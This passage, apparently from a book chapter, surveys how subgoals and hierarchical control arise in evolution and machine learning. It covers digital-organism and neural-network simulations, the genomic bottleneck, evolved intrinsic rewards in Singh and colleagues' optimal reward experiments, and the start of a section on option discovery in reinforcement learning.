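A subgoal doesn't arise merely because it would be useful. Suppose the learner facing 1,048,576 sequences of ten actions receives a reward only at the end. It will try about 524,000 sequences on average before its first success. Until then, nothing marks the midpoint as more valuable than any other state. Only a learner that already recognizes the midpoint can reduce the search to 2,048 tries. It might recognize the midpoint because evolution has made it respond to such states, because it met the midpoint in an easier task, or because it has a general tendency to seek out states of that type. Each needs its own explanation.

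Natural selection has the same problem over a longer period. A heritable change that gives an animal only half of a routine spreads only if that half already helps it to survive or reproduce, or if the change has some unrelated benefit. Simon's model meets this requirement because its intermediate forms are stable from the start, as does his safe because its lock is defective.

The criterion of Solway and colleagues assumes even more, because it scores hierarchies against optimal behaviour that must be known in advance. They do not claim that people perform this calculation, and they leave open how people reach similar results. One possibility they mention is learning to predict what comes next, which can reveal bottlenecks without any reward.

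Dawkins readily reasoned from what would be useful to an animal, but he warns that such reasoning can suggest hypotheses and cannot tell us about physiological mechanisms. Simulations support this warning. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) evolved networks on hierarchically structured tasks, and the networks did not become hierarchical unless selection also penalised connections.

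## Simulated evolution of nested structure

Biologists can rarely check whether half of a routine was already useful to some ancestor, because most of the intermediate forms are extinct. A computer simulation of evolution can store every intermediate form. It starts with a population of individuals, each defined by heritable settings such as the connections of a small network. The program scores the individuals on a task, copies high scorers more often than low scorers, and introduces random mutations into the copies. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. The researchers decide what earns a score, which greatly affects what evolves, but they don't specify how an individual should do the task.

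### Rewards for the simpler steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes evolution among digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors altered, added or deleted instructions. The programs competed for processing time. A program that correctly computed a logical function of 32-bit input strings received more time and so multiplied faster.

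Programs earned this bonus by computing any of nine functions with every digit correct. The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), returns a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' only logical instruction was nand ("not both"), and EQU needs at least five nands, coordinated with instructions that fetch, move and return the strings. The bonus doubled with each nand a function required, so the simplest functions multiplied a program's share of processing time by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32.

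The researchers then varied which functions paid:

| Functions that earned a bonus | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and the simpler functions, except one or two | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row produced about 21.5 million different genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions. They produced more because their programs stayed smaller and reproduced faster.

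The mutation rate explains why those attempts had almost no chance of succeeding. Copying turns a given instruction into one particular other instruction about once in 10,000 copies, and a run contains roughly 57 million births, so any single change of this kind occurs thousands of times. A particular pair of changes occurs in the same birth about once in two runs, and a particular set of three about once in 17,500 runs. Getting from the ancestor to EQU takes at least about 16 changes. A lineage can also collect changes one at a time that are useless on their own, but further mutations can undo them before the rest appear. Evolution can reach only what is one or two mutations away from something selection already preserves. In all 23 successful populations in the first row, the birth that produced EQU involved only one or two mutations.

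The bonuses for simpler functions preserved instructions that EQU later used. Lenski and colleagues traced one population in full. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program could perform.

No particular simple function was indispensable. The researchers tried all 36 ways of withholding the bonus from one or two of the eight, and EQU evolved at least once under each. A general principle should have this kind of independence from detail. However, the researchers tested nothing between two unrewarded functions and all eight, so the experiment doesn't show how many can go unrewarded before EQU stops evolving.

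The building blocks did not behave much like Simon's stable subassemblies. Of the 23 mutations that produced EQU, 20 also destroyed at least one simpler function, because evolution broke up old parts to make the new one. Sometimes fitness fell first. In the traced population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried that genotype, yet when the researchers reversed the mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. The result was a complicated computation made from parts with earlier uses, but hardly a stock of subroutines that the program could run on demand.

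Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by choosing a function that builds on other useful functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but it leaves open how hierarchy could arise without a designer. The environment would have to reward simple steps that happen to lead towards harder ones, and in this experiment people chose the rewards.

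### Goals that change but share parts

The rewards stayed fixed throughout each run. By contrast, in experiments reported in 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon repeatedly switched evolving networks between several goals, each of which combined the same sub-problems in a different way. A "goal" here is the relation between inputs and outputs that selection currently favours, not something the network pursues. The networks became modular, meaning they divided into clusters with many connections within them and few between them. The clusters corresponded to the shared sub-problems.

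A toy calculation, much simpler than their networks, shows how alternating between environments can separate parts. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, x and y, and returns ax + by, where evolution sets a and b. In the first environment, both inputs are always 1 and the correct output is 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 will work, and nearly all of these solutions mix the two inputs. In the second environment, the inputs are 1 and −1 and the correct output is again 1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 works in both environments, and with these values the unit ignores y, which it never needed. A population that settles at a = b = 0.5 in the first environment will move by the shortest route to a = 1 and b = 0 when the second arrives, and it won't have to move again when the environments alternate.

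In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied a mathematical model of such changing goals. In work of this kind, evolution can also be much faster than under a constant goal, which is surprising because a changing target seems harder to reach.

Bacteria provide some support, since those that live in changing environments usually have more modular metabolic networks than those in stable ones. But under this explanation, the goals have to keep switching to maintain the modules, so it cannot account for modules whose task hardly changes, such as the gene network that lays out the segments of a fruit fly's body. Modules can also exist side by side without forming a hierarchy.

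### A price on connections

Mengistu and colleagues obtained nested structure under an unchanging task by penalizing networks for their connections. Their networks receive eight binary inputs and return one answer. In the main problem, the correct answer comes from three stages: AND of each neighbouring pair of inputs, then XOR ("exactly one is true") of each neighbouring pair of results, then AND of the remaining two values. For example, the inputs 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 become 0 1 0 1, then 1 1, and finally 1. A network's performance is the percentage of all 256 possible input combinations that it answers correctly. Computing an intermediate result does not itself raise the score, and a network can achieve a perfect score without doing so.

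The researchers evolved 30 populations for performance alone and another 30 for both performance and short connections. They measured connection length by summing the squared lengths of all the connections, after the program had placed the inner neurons to minimize that sum. Each population contained 1,000 networks and evolved for 25,000 generations.

Final performance was similar in the two groups, although the populations penalized for connections reached a solution sooner. Networks selected for performance alone tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer, while those also penalized for connections tended to solve the small problems first and then combine the answers.

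To measure this, the researchers checked whether any neuron's output, or the summed output of any group of neurons within a layer, separated the true cases of a sub-problem from the false ones. They also gave each network a hierarchy score, which is high when a few neurons can influence much of the network through their outgoing connections and most can influence little of it. The share of sub-problems a network solved correlated at 0.96 with this score and at 0.87 with a modularity score.

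These networks did not need the rewards for simpler functions that EQU required, probably because they received partial credit. A digital organism had to get all 32 digits right to earn a reward, while a logic network's score rose even when it improved from 230 correct answers to 231. Partial credit on the whole task can apparently partly replace separate rewards for its parts.

Penalizing connections leads to nesting partly for geometric reasons. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolving or testing them, and those with few connections tended to have high hierarchy scores. Selection for fewer connections therefore pushes a population into a range where most networks are hierarchical in form. The solved sub-problems are better evidence because they concern what a network computes as well as how it is connected.

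Hierarchical networks also adapted faster. The researchers took 30 networks from each group that solved the first problem perfectly, and used each to start 30 new populations on a second problem that shared some sub-problems with the first. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost solved the second problem in fewer generations for three pairs of problems. A part that computes XOR, for instance, needs little rewiring to compute EQU.

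Modularity cannot fully explain the faster adaptation. Earlier experiments had shown that modular networks adapt quickly, so the researchers evolved another set of networks for performance, minimal wiring and low modularity. These were no more modular than the networks selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more sub-problems and adapted faster. Sparseness might still explain the difference, since a network with fewer connections has fewer things to get right. Mengistu and colleagues concede that it could account for some or even all of the faster adaptation.

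The main result held for other logic problems, networks with two or three outputs, connections that skipped layers, and populations that started with sparse networks. It also held when the cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time.

But the connection cost was not enough on its own. The researchers also rewarded networks for producing different outputs from the rest of the population, and without this reward evolution did not reliably produce working networks in either group. A likely reason is that a population can get stuck on networks that always return "false", which score 86% because "false" is correct for 220 of the 256 inputs.

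The layer sizes also suited the problem. The layers had eight, four, four, two and one neurons, exactly what the nested solution requires if each XOR uses two neurons in the layer before it. Both groups had these layers, so the layers cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they made the nested solution easy to reach. All the problems were nested too, and Mengistu and colleagues leave open whether a connection cost produces hierarchy on tasks without that structure.

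These networks also don't have goals in any sense that matters for behaviour. Signals pass through them once, from input to output. A neuron that computes an XOR has solved a sub-problem, but the network doesn't steer towards any state of the world and has nothing to correct if someone disturbs it.

### Robots in a maze

Paine and Tani (2005), in *How hierarchical control self-organizes in artificial adaptive systems*, evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in a simulated maze. Sequences of left and right turns lead from a fixed starting point to eight goal positions. The robot has to avoid walls from moment to moment while also making the correct sequence of turns.

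The controllers were recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another so that past activity affects what happens next. The internal state γ of each neuron changes according to

τ × dγ/dt = −γ + weighted input from other neurons and sensors

where τ is the neuron's time constant. With τ = 1 a neuron follows its input almost immediately, and with τ = 50 it takes about fifty times as long to respond. Evolution set the time constants, within a range of 1 to 70, along with the connection weights. It also set 12 pairs of starting values for two "task neurons", so that a single network could produce different routes from different starting values. The fitness function gave up to 1 point for driving fast and straight without approaching walls, and 10 points for each new goal that the robot reached twice from the same starting values.

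The researchers compared two network designs, each with 81 connections between neurons. One had nine neurons, all connected to one another. The other had eleven neurons, split into an upper and a lower group that could communicate only through two of the eleven, called the bottleneck neurons. Here the bottleneck is in the wiring, unlike the doorways discussed earlier. The lower group received the sensor signals and drove the wheels, and the upper group contained the task neurons. Over 20 runs of 200 generations, the robots with a bottleneck reached 5.1 goals on average, compared with 2.3 for the fully connected ones.

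Paine and Tani then tested one of the successful controllers by disconnecting the upper group and holding the two bottleneck neurons at fixed values, in 441 combinations. Some combinations made the robot turn left at the junction, some made it turn right, and others drove it into a wall. With a "left" setting, the robot veered left but moved away from the wall whenever it came too close, and so followed the wall round the corner. The lower group had therefore evolved two reusable routines with some ability to correct themselves, and the activity of the two bottleneck neurons determined which one ran. This is good evidence for levelled control because it comes from intervening on the mechanism.

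The upper group was much less flexible. When the researchers cut its connections with the lower group, its activity went through nearly the same changes as before, although it no longer received information about what the robot was doing. It was running a timed programme of turns, so if something held the robot up in a corridor, the signal for the next turn would presumably arrive too early. Paine and Tani acknowledge that a less static environment would require more feedback from the lower group. The robot ends up at a goal position, but nothing inside it corrects towards that position, so the levels of control that evolved do not amount to a hierarchy of subgoals.

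Much of the division of labour came from evolution. It set the neurons' time constants, with medians of 1 for the neurons driving the wheels, 41 for the bottleneck neurons and 52 for the task neurons. Fully connected networks also evolved fast output neurons and slow task neurons, so this difference in speed does not depend on the bottleneck. It may depend on the task neurons, whose starting values had to determine a whole route and therefore needed a lasting effect.

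The bottleneck itself never evolved. A fully connected network of eleven neurons has 121 weights, and 40 of them would have to be zero to reproduce the two groups. The program had no mutation that removed a connection, and the fitness function did not reward partial progress toward that separation. Paine and Tani attribute the failure to the difficulty of searching so large a space. They add that another evolutionary method, which could prune connections explicitly, had not been reported to divide networks into functional levels either, so being able to remove connections is probably not enough. A fitness penalty for each connection might help, since it would reward every removal individually, but this experiment did not include one.

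A flat network may be able to do the same job. Paine and Tani mention that other researchers had evolved a single network without modules for a sequence task that seemed to need them. This evidence suggests that separate levels make a controller easier to evolve, but it doesn't prove that the task requires them.

In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, Yamashita and Tani (2008) later gave the neurons in a humanoid robot's network different timescales from the start, and the network divided continuous behaviour into reusable pieces that it could combine in new sequences. In the maze robots, by contrast, the researchers had supplied the wiring and evolution had found the timescales. In both cases, some of the separation between levels existed before adaptation began.

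### Evolving the division of a task

The maze robots started with complete controllers and did not learn. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) instead used evolution to improve how robots learn. In one of the thesis's experiments, simulated robots had to find batteries to stay alive and exchange genetic information with other robots to reproduce. There was no explicit score for good behavior. A robot's chance of leaving offspring by mating depended on its energy level at the time. An evolved network chose between foraging and mating, and the robots learned how to do each through reinforcement learning. Evolution also adjusted the learning settings and soon reduced random exploration to zero.

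These robots did about as well as robots evolved under a conventional central selection procedure, so a hand-written score and hand-tuned learning settings are less essential than they might appear. But Elfwing built in the two levels and decided that the choice would be between foraging and mating.

The thesis also gives a reason for caution about concluding that a task needs subroutines. In an early study, two robots learned to mate much better when they could choose actions that repeated for several steps, and the researchers concluded that the task required such actions. The robots later learned to mate satisfactorily without them, with a different learning algorithm and a finer representation of the robot's situation. Elfwing calls the earlier conclusion premature.

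Elfwing, Uchibe and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Development of Hierarchical Learning Structures*, went further and evolved the hierarchy of subtasks itself. They used MAXQ, a reinforcement learning method that splits a task into subtasks and learns a policy for each. A human designer normally has to provide the split, but the team generated it with genetic programming, a form of simulated evolution that varies and recombines programs, usually in the shape of trees. The system learned policies for the evolved hierarchies, and the results guided the search for better ones.

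The simulated robot had to find a battery, pick it up and carry it back to a nest. According to Elfwing's summary, the evolved hierarchies depended strongly on the environment as well as the task. Evolution also tended towards minimal hierarchies, which gave the robot as few elementary subtasks as possible to choose from in each type of situation. This fits the earlier calculation, in which merely having an irrelevant corner routine available slowed learning.

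This experiment comes closest of these to evolving a division into subtasks for a system that acts and learns, but it started with a good deal of help. MAXQ provided the mechanism for running one task inside another, and genetic programming can only combine elements a programmer has given it.

Unlike animals, the robots could also inherit learned policies along with the hierarchy, because MAXQ learns the policy of a subtask independently of the larger task that uses it. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. It could outperform Darwinian inheritance when the environment was difficult enough that reaching a subgoal took a mixture of elementary subtasks.

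## What evolution can pass on: rewards, not detailed goals

Elfwing's simulated robots could inherit policies that their parents had learned, but animals can't. Apart from what the young pick up by imitation or teaching, nearly everything that selection passes on has to fit into a genome, and a growing embryo has to build a brain from it. This limits how detailed an inherited goal can be, although the genome's limited size is only part of the reason.

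### How much fits into a genome

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares how much information the human genome can hold with how much is needed to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives the whole genome a capacity of about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has around 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 100 trillion connections needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if all of it were used to specify the brain's wiring.

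A genome can have room to specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them has about 91,000 entries. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the worm's genome holds up to 200 million bits, enough for about 2,000 such tables at one bit per entry.

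In larger animals, the genome has to contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of every connection. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

The size of the gap depends on how one counts. *Lost in translation* cites an estimate of one bit per synapse, which makes the human brain's list only about 17,000 times too long for the genome. *Constructive connectomics* points out that such lists overstate what the genome must supply, because they allow for every imaginable wiring pattern, while growing nerve fibres can produce only some. The objection to the numbers is fair, but it supports the conclusion that animals inherit a recipe. The genome's capacity also varies between species. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, although even that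 would be about 15,000 times too small for his list.

A genome can still pass on quite elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in the length and complexity of their tunnels. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents, so whatever rules produce it must fit into a mouse's genome.

Local facts are harder to inherit, for a different reason. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit groves are. Storing a location would take little space, since 20 bits are enough to pick out one of a million places. But that location would be useless to descendants who live elsewhere or are born after the grove has died. So environmental change does more than limited capacity to explain why a genome doesn't contain a map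 of particular goals, though limited capacity does explain why it can't contain a finished brain.

### Squeezing a skill through a small network

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much of a skill can survive this kind of bottleneck. They trained an artificial network, representing the brain, to read handwritten digits. It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them connection strengths. Much smaller networks represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that real neurons carry. A small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced the large network's connections.

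In each round, the large network trained on 10,000 images, and the small networks then learned to approximate its connection strengths. Their approximation became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the researchers measured how well a newly built large network could recognise digits before any training.

A network with random connections classifies about 10% of digits correctly, and ordinary training raises this to 98%. A network built from a "genome" of only 1,973 numbers, a 322-fold compression, classified 94% correctly before any training. With 613 numbers, a 1,038-fold compression, it still classified 79% correctly. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, so it had depended on which connections were strong and which were weak, as well as on the overall mix of strengths.

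The experiments on transfer bear more directly on what a genome should contain. A genome made for digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing pictures, although Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compression would keep whatever was generally useful. They got a better result when they trained a nine-layer network on photographs of things like aeroplanes and cats, then had it learn to read house numbers. When they passed only its first layer through the bottleneck, the network reached 50% correct after about 3.2 passes through the training images, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. But passing on the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers probably detect features that many kinds of picture share, and the last ones features specific to the original categories.

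They saw a similar effect in a simulated running animal. When its network was trained from random connections, the animal often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding on its back. With networks that had gone through the bottleneck, it ran normally. These networks also adapted faster than directly copied ones when the researchers increased gravity by half.

These experiments show that short genomes for complicated skills exist, but not that natural selection would find them. Both levels learned by gradient descent, which calculates from the errors how to change each number. What the large network learned also changed the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. There is some evidence from simulated evolution. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Stöckl, Lang and Maass,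 who evolved only the probabilities of connections between types of neuron and obtained networks with an innate ability to control movement. More recent work, such as *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), applies the bottleneck to modular networks whose internal connections stay fixed while only the output layer learns.

### Tastes that stand in for survival

In these cases, the genome passed on a ready-made skill. It can also pass on a reward and leave the animal to learn the skill. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls estimates that there may be around 100 primary rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes. They include pain, pleasant touch and the taste of food to a hungry animal.

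Rolls divides the learning that builds on these rewards into two stages. An animal first learns that the sight of a certain fruit goes with a good taste, and then learns how to get it. The genes only have to specify a detector for the taste, its connection to the reward system, and a general ability to learn. They do not have to specify what the fruit looks like or how to pick it. The exact number of rewards hardly matters for the capacity argument, because even if each took a million bits to specify, 100 of them would fill less than 2% of the human genome.

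Inherited rewards can also make an animal change goals. Rolls describes how a food loses its reward value as an animal eats its fill, while other rewards keep theirs. The animal then turns to something else and ends up with a wider range of nutrients, without its brain needing to represent a balanced diet.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had described the logic of such arrangements in 1974. Natural selection tests a diet by whether the eater survives and reproduces, which is slow and wasteful. A taste for sweetness can partly replace that test within one animal's life, because sweet foods usually nourished its ancestors. Campbell called such a stand-in a vicarious selector. These selectors are nested, since selection among ancestors shaped the taste, which then shapes the eating habits each animal learns.

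A stand-in can go wrong, as it does when something sweet contains no nutrients. What happens next depends on whether the animal treats sweetness as valuable in itself or as a hint that it can correct. Dayan (2022) argues for the correctable hint in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. Digestion takes so long that an animal can't easily tell which of its actions led to a nourishing meal. Taste gives it an early guess. In Dayan's model, each state s has an inherited guess φ(s), and the change in this guess enters the prediction error:

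δ = R + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the earlier formula without discounting and with an extra term in square brackets. Suppose that φ is 1 from the first taste until digestion is over and 0 at all other times. Tasting something sweet then immediately adds 1 to the prediction error, and the end of digestion subtracts 1. If the food was nourishing, a digestive reward of 1 offsets the subtraction. If it was only a sweetener, there is no such reward, and over many meals the learned value of tasting it falls to −1, which cancels the inherited guess. The taste has therefore sped up learning without permanently distorting the animal's choices.

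In some experiments that fit this account, an animal licks one substance while a tube delivers another into its stomach, which separates the taste of a food from its effects after swallowing. Dayan interprets the results to mean that taste determines the immediate pleasure, while the slower signal from the gut has more influence on how much the animal goes on to consume.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews older evidence that animals explore and manipulate things without first learning that this brings food. Monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to connect it with food or comfort. Curiosity also persists without further pairing with food, whereas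 a conditioned reinforcer usually loses its power once the pairing stops. Evolution therefore seems to have made some useful activities permanently rewarding.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues wanted to know when selection would favour a reward for something that does not itself increase fitness. They turned this into a search for the best reward function, meaning the rule that assigns a reward to each situation:

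r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of reward functions the learner could have, and h is the history of one whole life, in which the learner learns with r as its reward in an environment drawn at random from those it might live in. F(h) is the fitness of that life, E is the average over environments and chance events, and "arg max" selects the r with the highest average fitness. The learner tries only to increase its own reward and never receives F, which is used to select the reward function.

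R has to include reward functions that copy fitness, such as one that rewards each child and nothing else. The best function in R can therefore never do worse than these. If another function does better, selection can favour it.

### Two boxes and a hungry agent

Their main experiment uses a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes sit in two of the corners, which gives six possible layouts, and they stay there throughout an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. An opened box is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escapes, so the agent has to open a closed box and eat in the next step. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent counts as hungry except for one step after each meal, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

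The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with a table that stores a value for each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. They averaged the results over 200 random environments. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

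The best reward functions had these values:

| Situation | Food throughout life | No food for the first 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
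| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both functions give eating the highest values. They also favour a half-open box over the other hungry states, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. When food is available throughout life, the half-open box earns a positive reward. In the other condition, its reward is slightly negative but still 0.04 higher than the alternatives, and the agent acts on the difference between rewards.

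This difference matters most while the boxes are empty. An agent whose reward copies fitness gets −0.01 at every step, whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer opening boxes. An agent with the best reward function learns where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them, because opening them is the most rewarding thing it can do. Once food appears, this second agent's fitness rises at a nearly constant rate. The first agent improves only gradually, because it still has to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

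An open box has evolutionary value as a means to food, but for the agent during those first 10,000 steps, it is close to a final end. The agent had never eaten, so it could not have learned to value open boxes by connecting them with food.

The best reward function also improved the agent's behavior once there was food. The agent ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both, while agents whose reward copied fitness mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they spent so much time opening boxes that they didn't eat enough.

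### What the agent inherits and what it learns

In all six layouts, food comes from boxes that the agent has to open. The inherited reward captures this, while learning captures where the boxes are and how to get to them. A rough count shows how unequal the two contributions are. Choosing one of 54,000 reward functions takes less than 16 bits. The agent, by contrast, learns at least 864 separate values, one for each of its six actions in each of the 36 squares, for each of the four combinations of open and closed boxes. (The 16 bits don't include the detectors for boxes and hunger or the learning procedure itself, which an animal would also have to inherit.)

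However, the researchers built part of this division of labour into the experiment. None of their candidate reward functions could depend on the agent's location, so the search could not produce an inherited reward for being in a particular corner. Such a reward would probably have done badly here anyway, because any given corner contains a box in only three of the six layouts, but the experiment did not test this.

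### Why a desire for fitness is not enough

A reward for opening boxes can produce more meals than a reward for meals alone because the learner is limited. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method would eventually find the best policy from a simple reward for eating, but their agents don't live long enough. They quote a similar argument from Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who wrote in 2006 that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, it is better off also wanting intermediate things such as food and sex.

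Another of their experiments supports the point more strongly. An agent forages in three dead-end corridors on a 3-by-3 grid. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The agent can't see worms from a distance, and it plans with a faulty model of the world in which worms tend to be where it found them before. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms on average, while agents that moved at random ate about 60.5. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the agent had not recently taken in the same place, and agents with this function ate about 409 worms. The reward for novelty made up for the faulty model by keeping the agents searching.

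In Dayan's model, the inherited guess is a correctable hint whose effect disappears as the animal learns the true values. That is an advantage if the animal can learn them in time. The foraging agent never can, so it needs a reward for exploring that lasts all its life. A temporary bonus for opening boxes would also have to last longer than the 10,000 steps without food.

The size of such a reward can matter a great deal, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put food in one corner of the same grid and water in another. Fitness increased by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions. All those that beat the best function that simply copied fitness made thirst unpleasant to a hungry agent, but only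 a fairly narrow range of penalties worked, and the best was 0.04. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that the agent drank often and ate too little.

The benefit of inheriting a reward for drinking follows from the structure of the task, but the strength of the reward needs tuning, which selection might do in nature. An arbitrary reward for a useful intermediate state can still be worse than none, much as a badly chosen subgoal can make a search longer.

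### From exhaustive search to evolved rewards

The boxes experiment doesn't show whether mutation and selection could find such rewards. Singh and colleagues tried nearly every combination in their range, simulating 200 lives per candidate, or 10.8 million lives for each setting of the learning method. They also gave each reward function the learning rate and amount of exploration that suited it best. An exhaustive search like this can show that a good reward function exists, but not that a series of small changes, each an improvement, leads to it.

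Earlier work had already let rewards evolve. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman gave simulated creatures two neural networks, one that chose actions and another that evaluated the creature's situation. Evolution set the initial connection strengths of both networks, according to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The creatures could therefore inherit a standard of what was good for them and learn how to meet it. Singh, Lewis and Barto note that, unlike their own work, Ackley and Littman's evolved the equivalent of a learned evaluation directly, rather than a primary reward from which the creature would learn one.

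Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, reused the task with food and water but replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which Elfwing and colleagues had used to evolve hierarchies of subtasks. Each reward function was a small program. When the programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward did better than the best one from the exhaustive search, because it could use finer values than that search's fixed steps allowed.

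Niekum also let the reward depend on the agent's position, which the original experiments had not allowed. Evolution was slower for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward function. Adding two or four irrelevant variables, which were random numbers, slowed it relatively little. These were early results on one small task, but they answer part of the objection by showing that simulated evolution can find rewards of this kind and pick out the useful variables from a longer list.

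Someone still had to supply the list, which included thirst and, in the other experiment, the states of the boxes as ready-made variables. An animal also has to evolve the detectors, and a detector is useless until something in the brain responds to it. Singh and colleagues also chose the range of reward values after some experience with the boxes, and set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would usually be worthwhile. The experiments therefore support the claim that selection can favour an inherited reward for an intermediate state if that state is useful across many environments, the learner can already detect it, and the learner's life is too short to learn everything from fitness alone.

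Later researchers have loosened some of these restrictions. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) evolves rewards for the video game Pong by mutating the reward at each time step, without features chosen in advance. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes work in which evolved formulas give frequent rewards to simulated robots and to agents playing Atari games. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because each candidate reward can be scored only after at least one full lifetime of learning. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* adds that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the fitness of the others, so the best reward keeps changing.

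*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes writing the reward by hand, which avoids the search. An agent receives a reward for every living genotype related to its own, in proportion to how many genes they share. It must learn for itself how to keep those genes alive. The paper describes its experiments as future work. The boxes and worms suggest that a reward so close to fitness gives a short-lived learner very little guidance about what to do first.

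Singh and colleagues' agents are all flat systems. The inherited reward gives them something else to pursue but adds no level of control. Singh and colleagues suggest that such rewards could help an agent acquire skills to reuse in larger tasks, and Niekum also expects evolved rewards to help agents identify skills, but neither tested this. In 2007, Massimiliano Schembri, Marco Mirolli and Gianluca Baldassarre had already simulated a robot whose evolved internal rewards trained separate sub-skills. Evolution only had to supply a way for the robot to tell when it was getting better at these skills, and the robot learned the skills itself.

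## Artificial agents built to discover their own subgoals

Singh and colleagues' agents received an extra reward but had only one level at which to make choices. Many researchers in reinforcement learning instead give an agent an upper level that chooses options and a lower level that carries them out, and leave the agent to work out what the options should do. Because the designers built in the two levels, their presence doesn't show that the agent developed a hierarchy itself. The agent can still develop the content of the options, which includes the stretches of behaviour it uses as units and the states they lead to.

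Klissarov and colleagues define option discovery as constructing all the parts of every option. There are far too many combinations to try, so many methods give each option its own pseudo-reward and let the agent learn the option's policy by trial and error. The hard part is then deciding what each option should be rewarded for.

### Looking for doorways

Bottleneck states are an obvious candidate for subgoals, since the best subgoals in Solway and colleagues' examples were mostly bottlenecks. The bottleneck methods that Klissarov and colleagues review mostly treat states as points on a map and connect two points when a single step leads from one to the other. They then look for points that many routes share.

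McGovern and Barto proposed an early measure in 2001, which compares runs in which the agent reached its goal with runs in which it failed:

DD(s) = (product of P(s) over the successful runs) × (product of 1 − P(s) over the failed runs)

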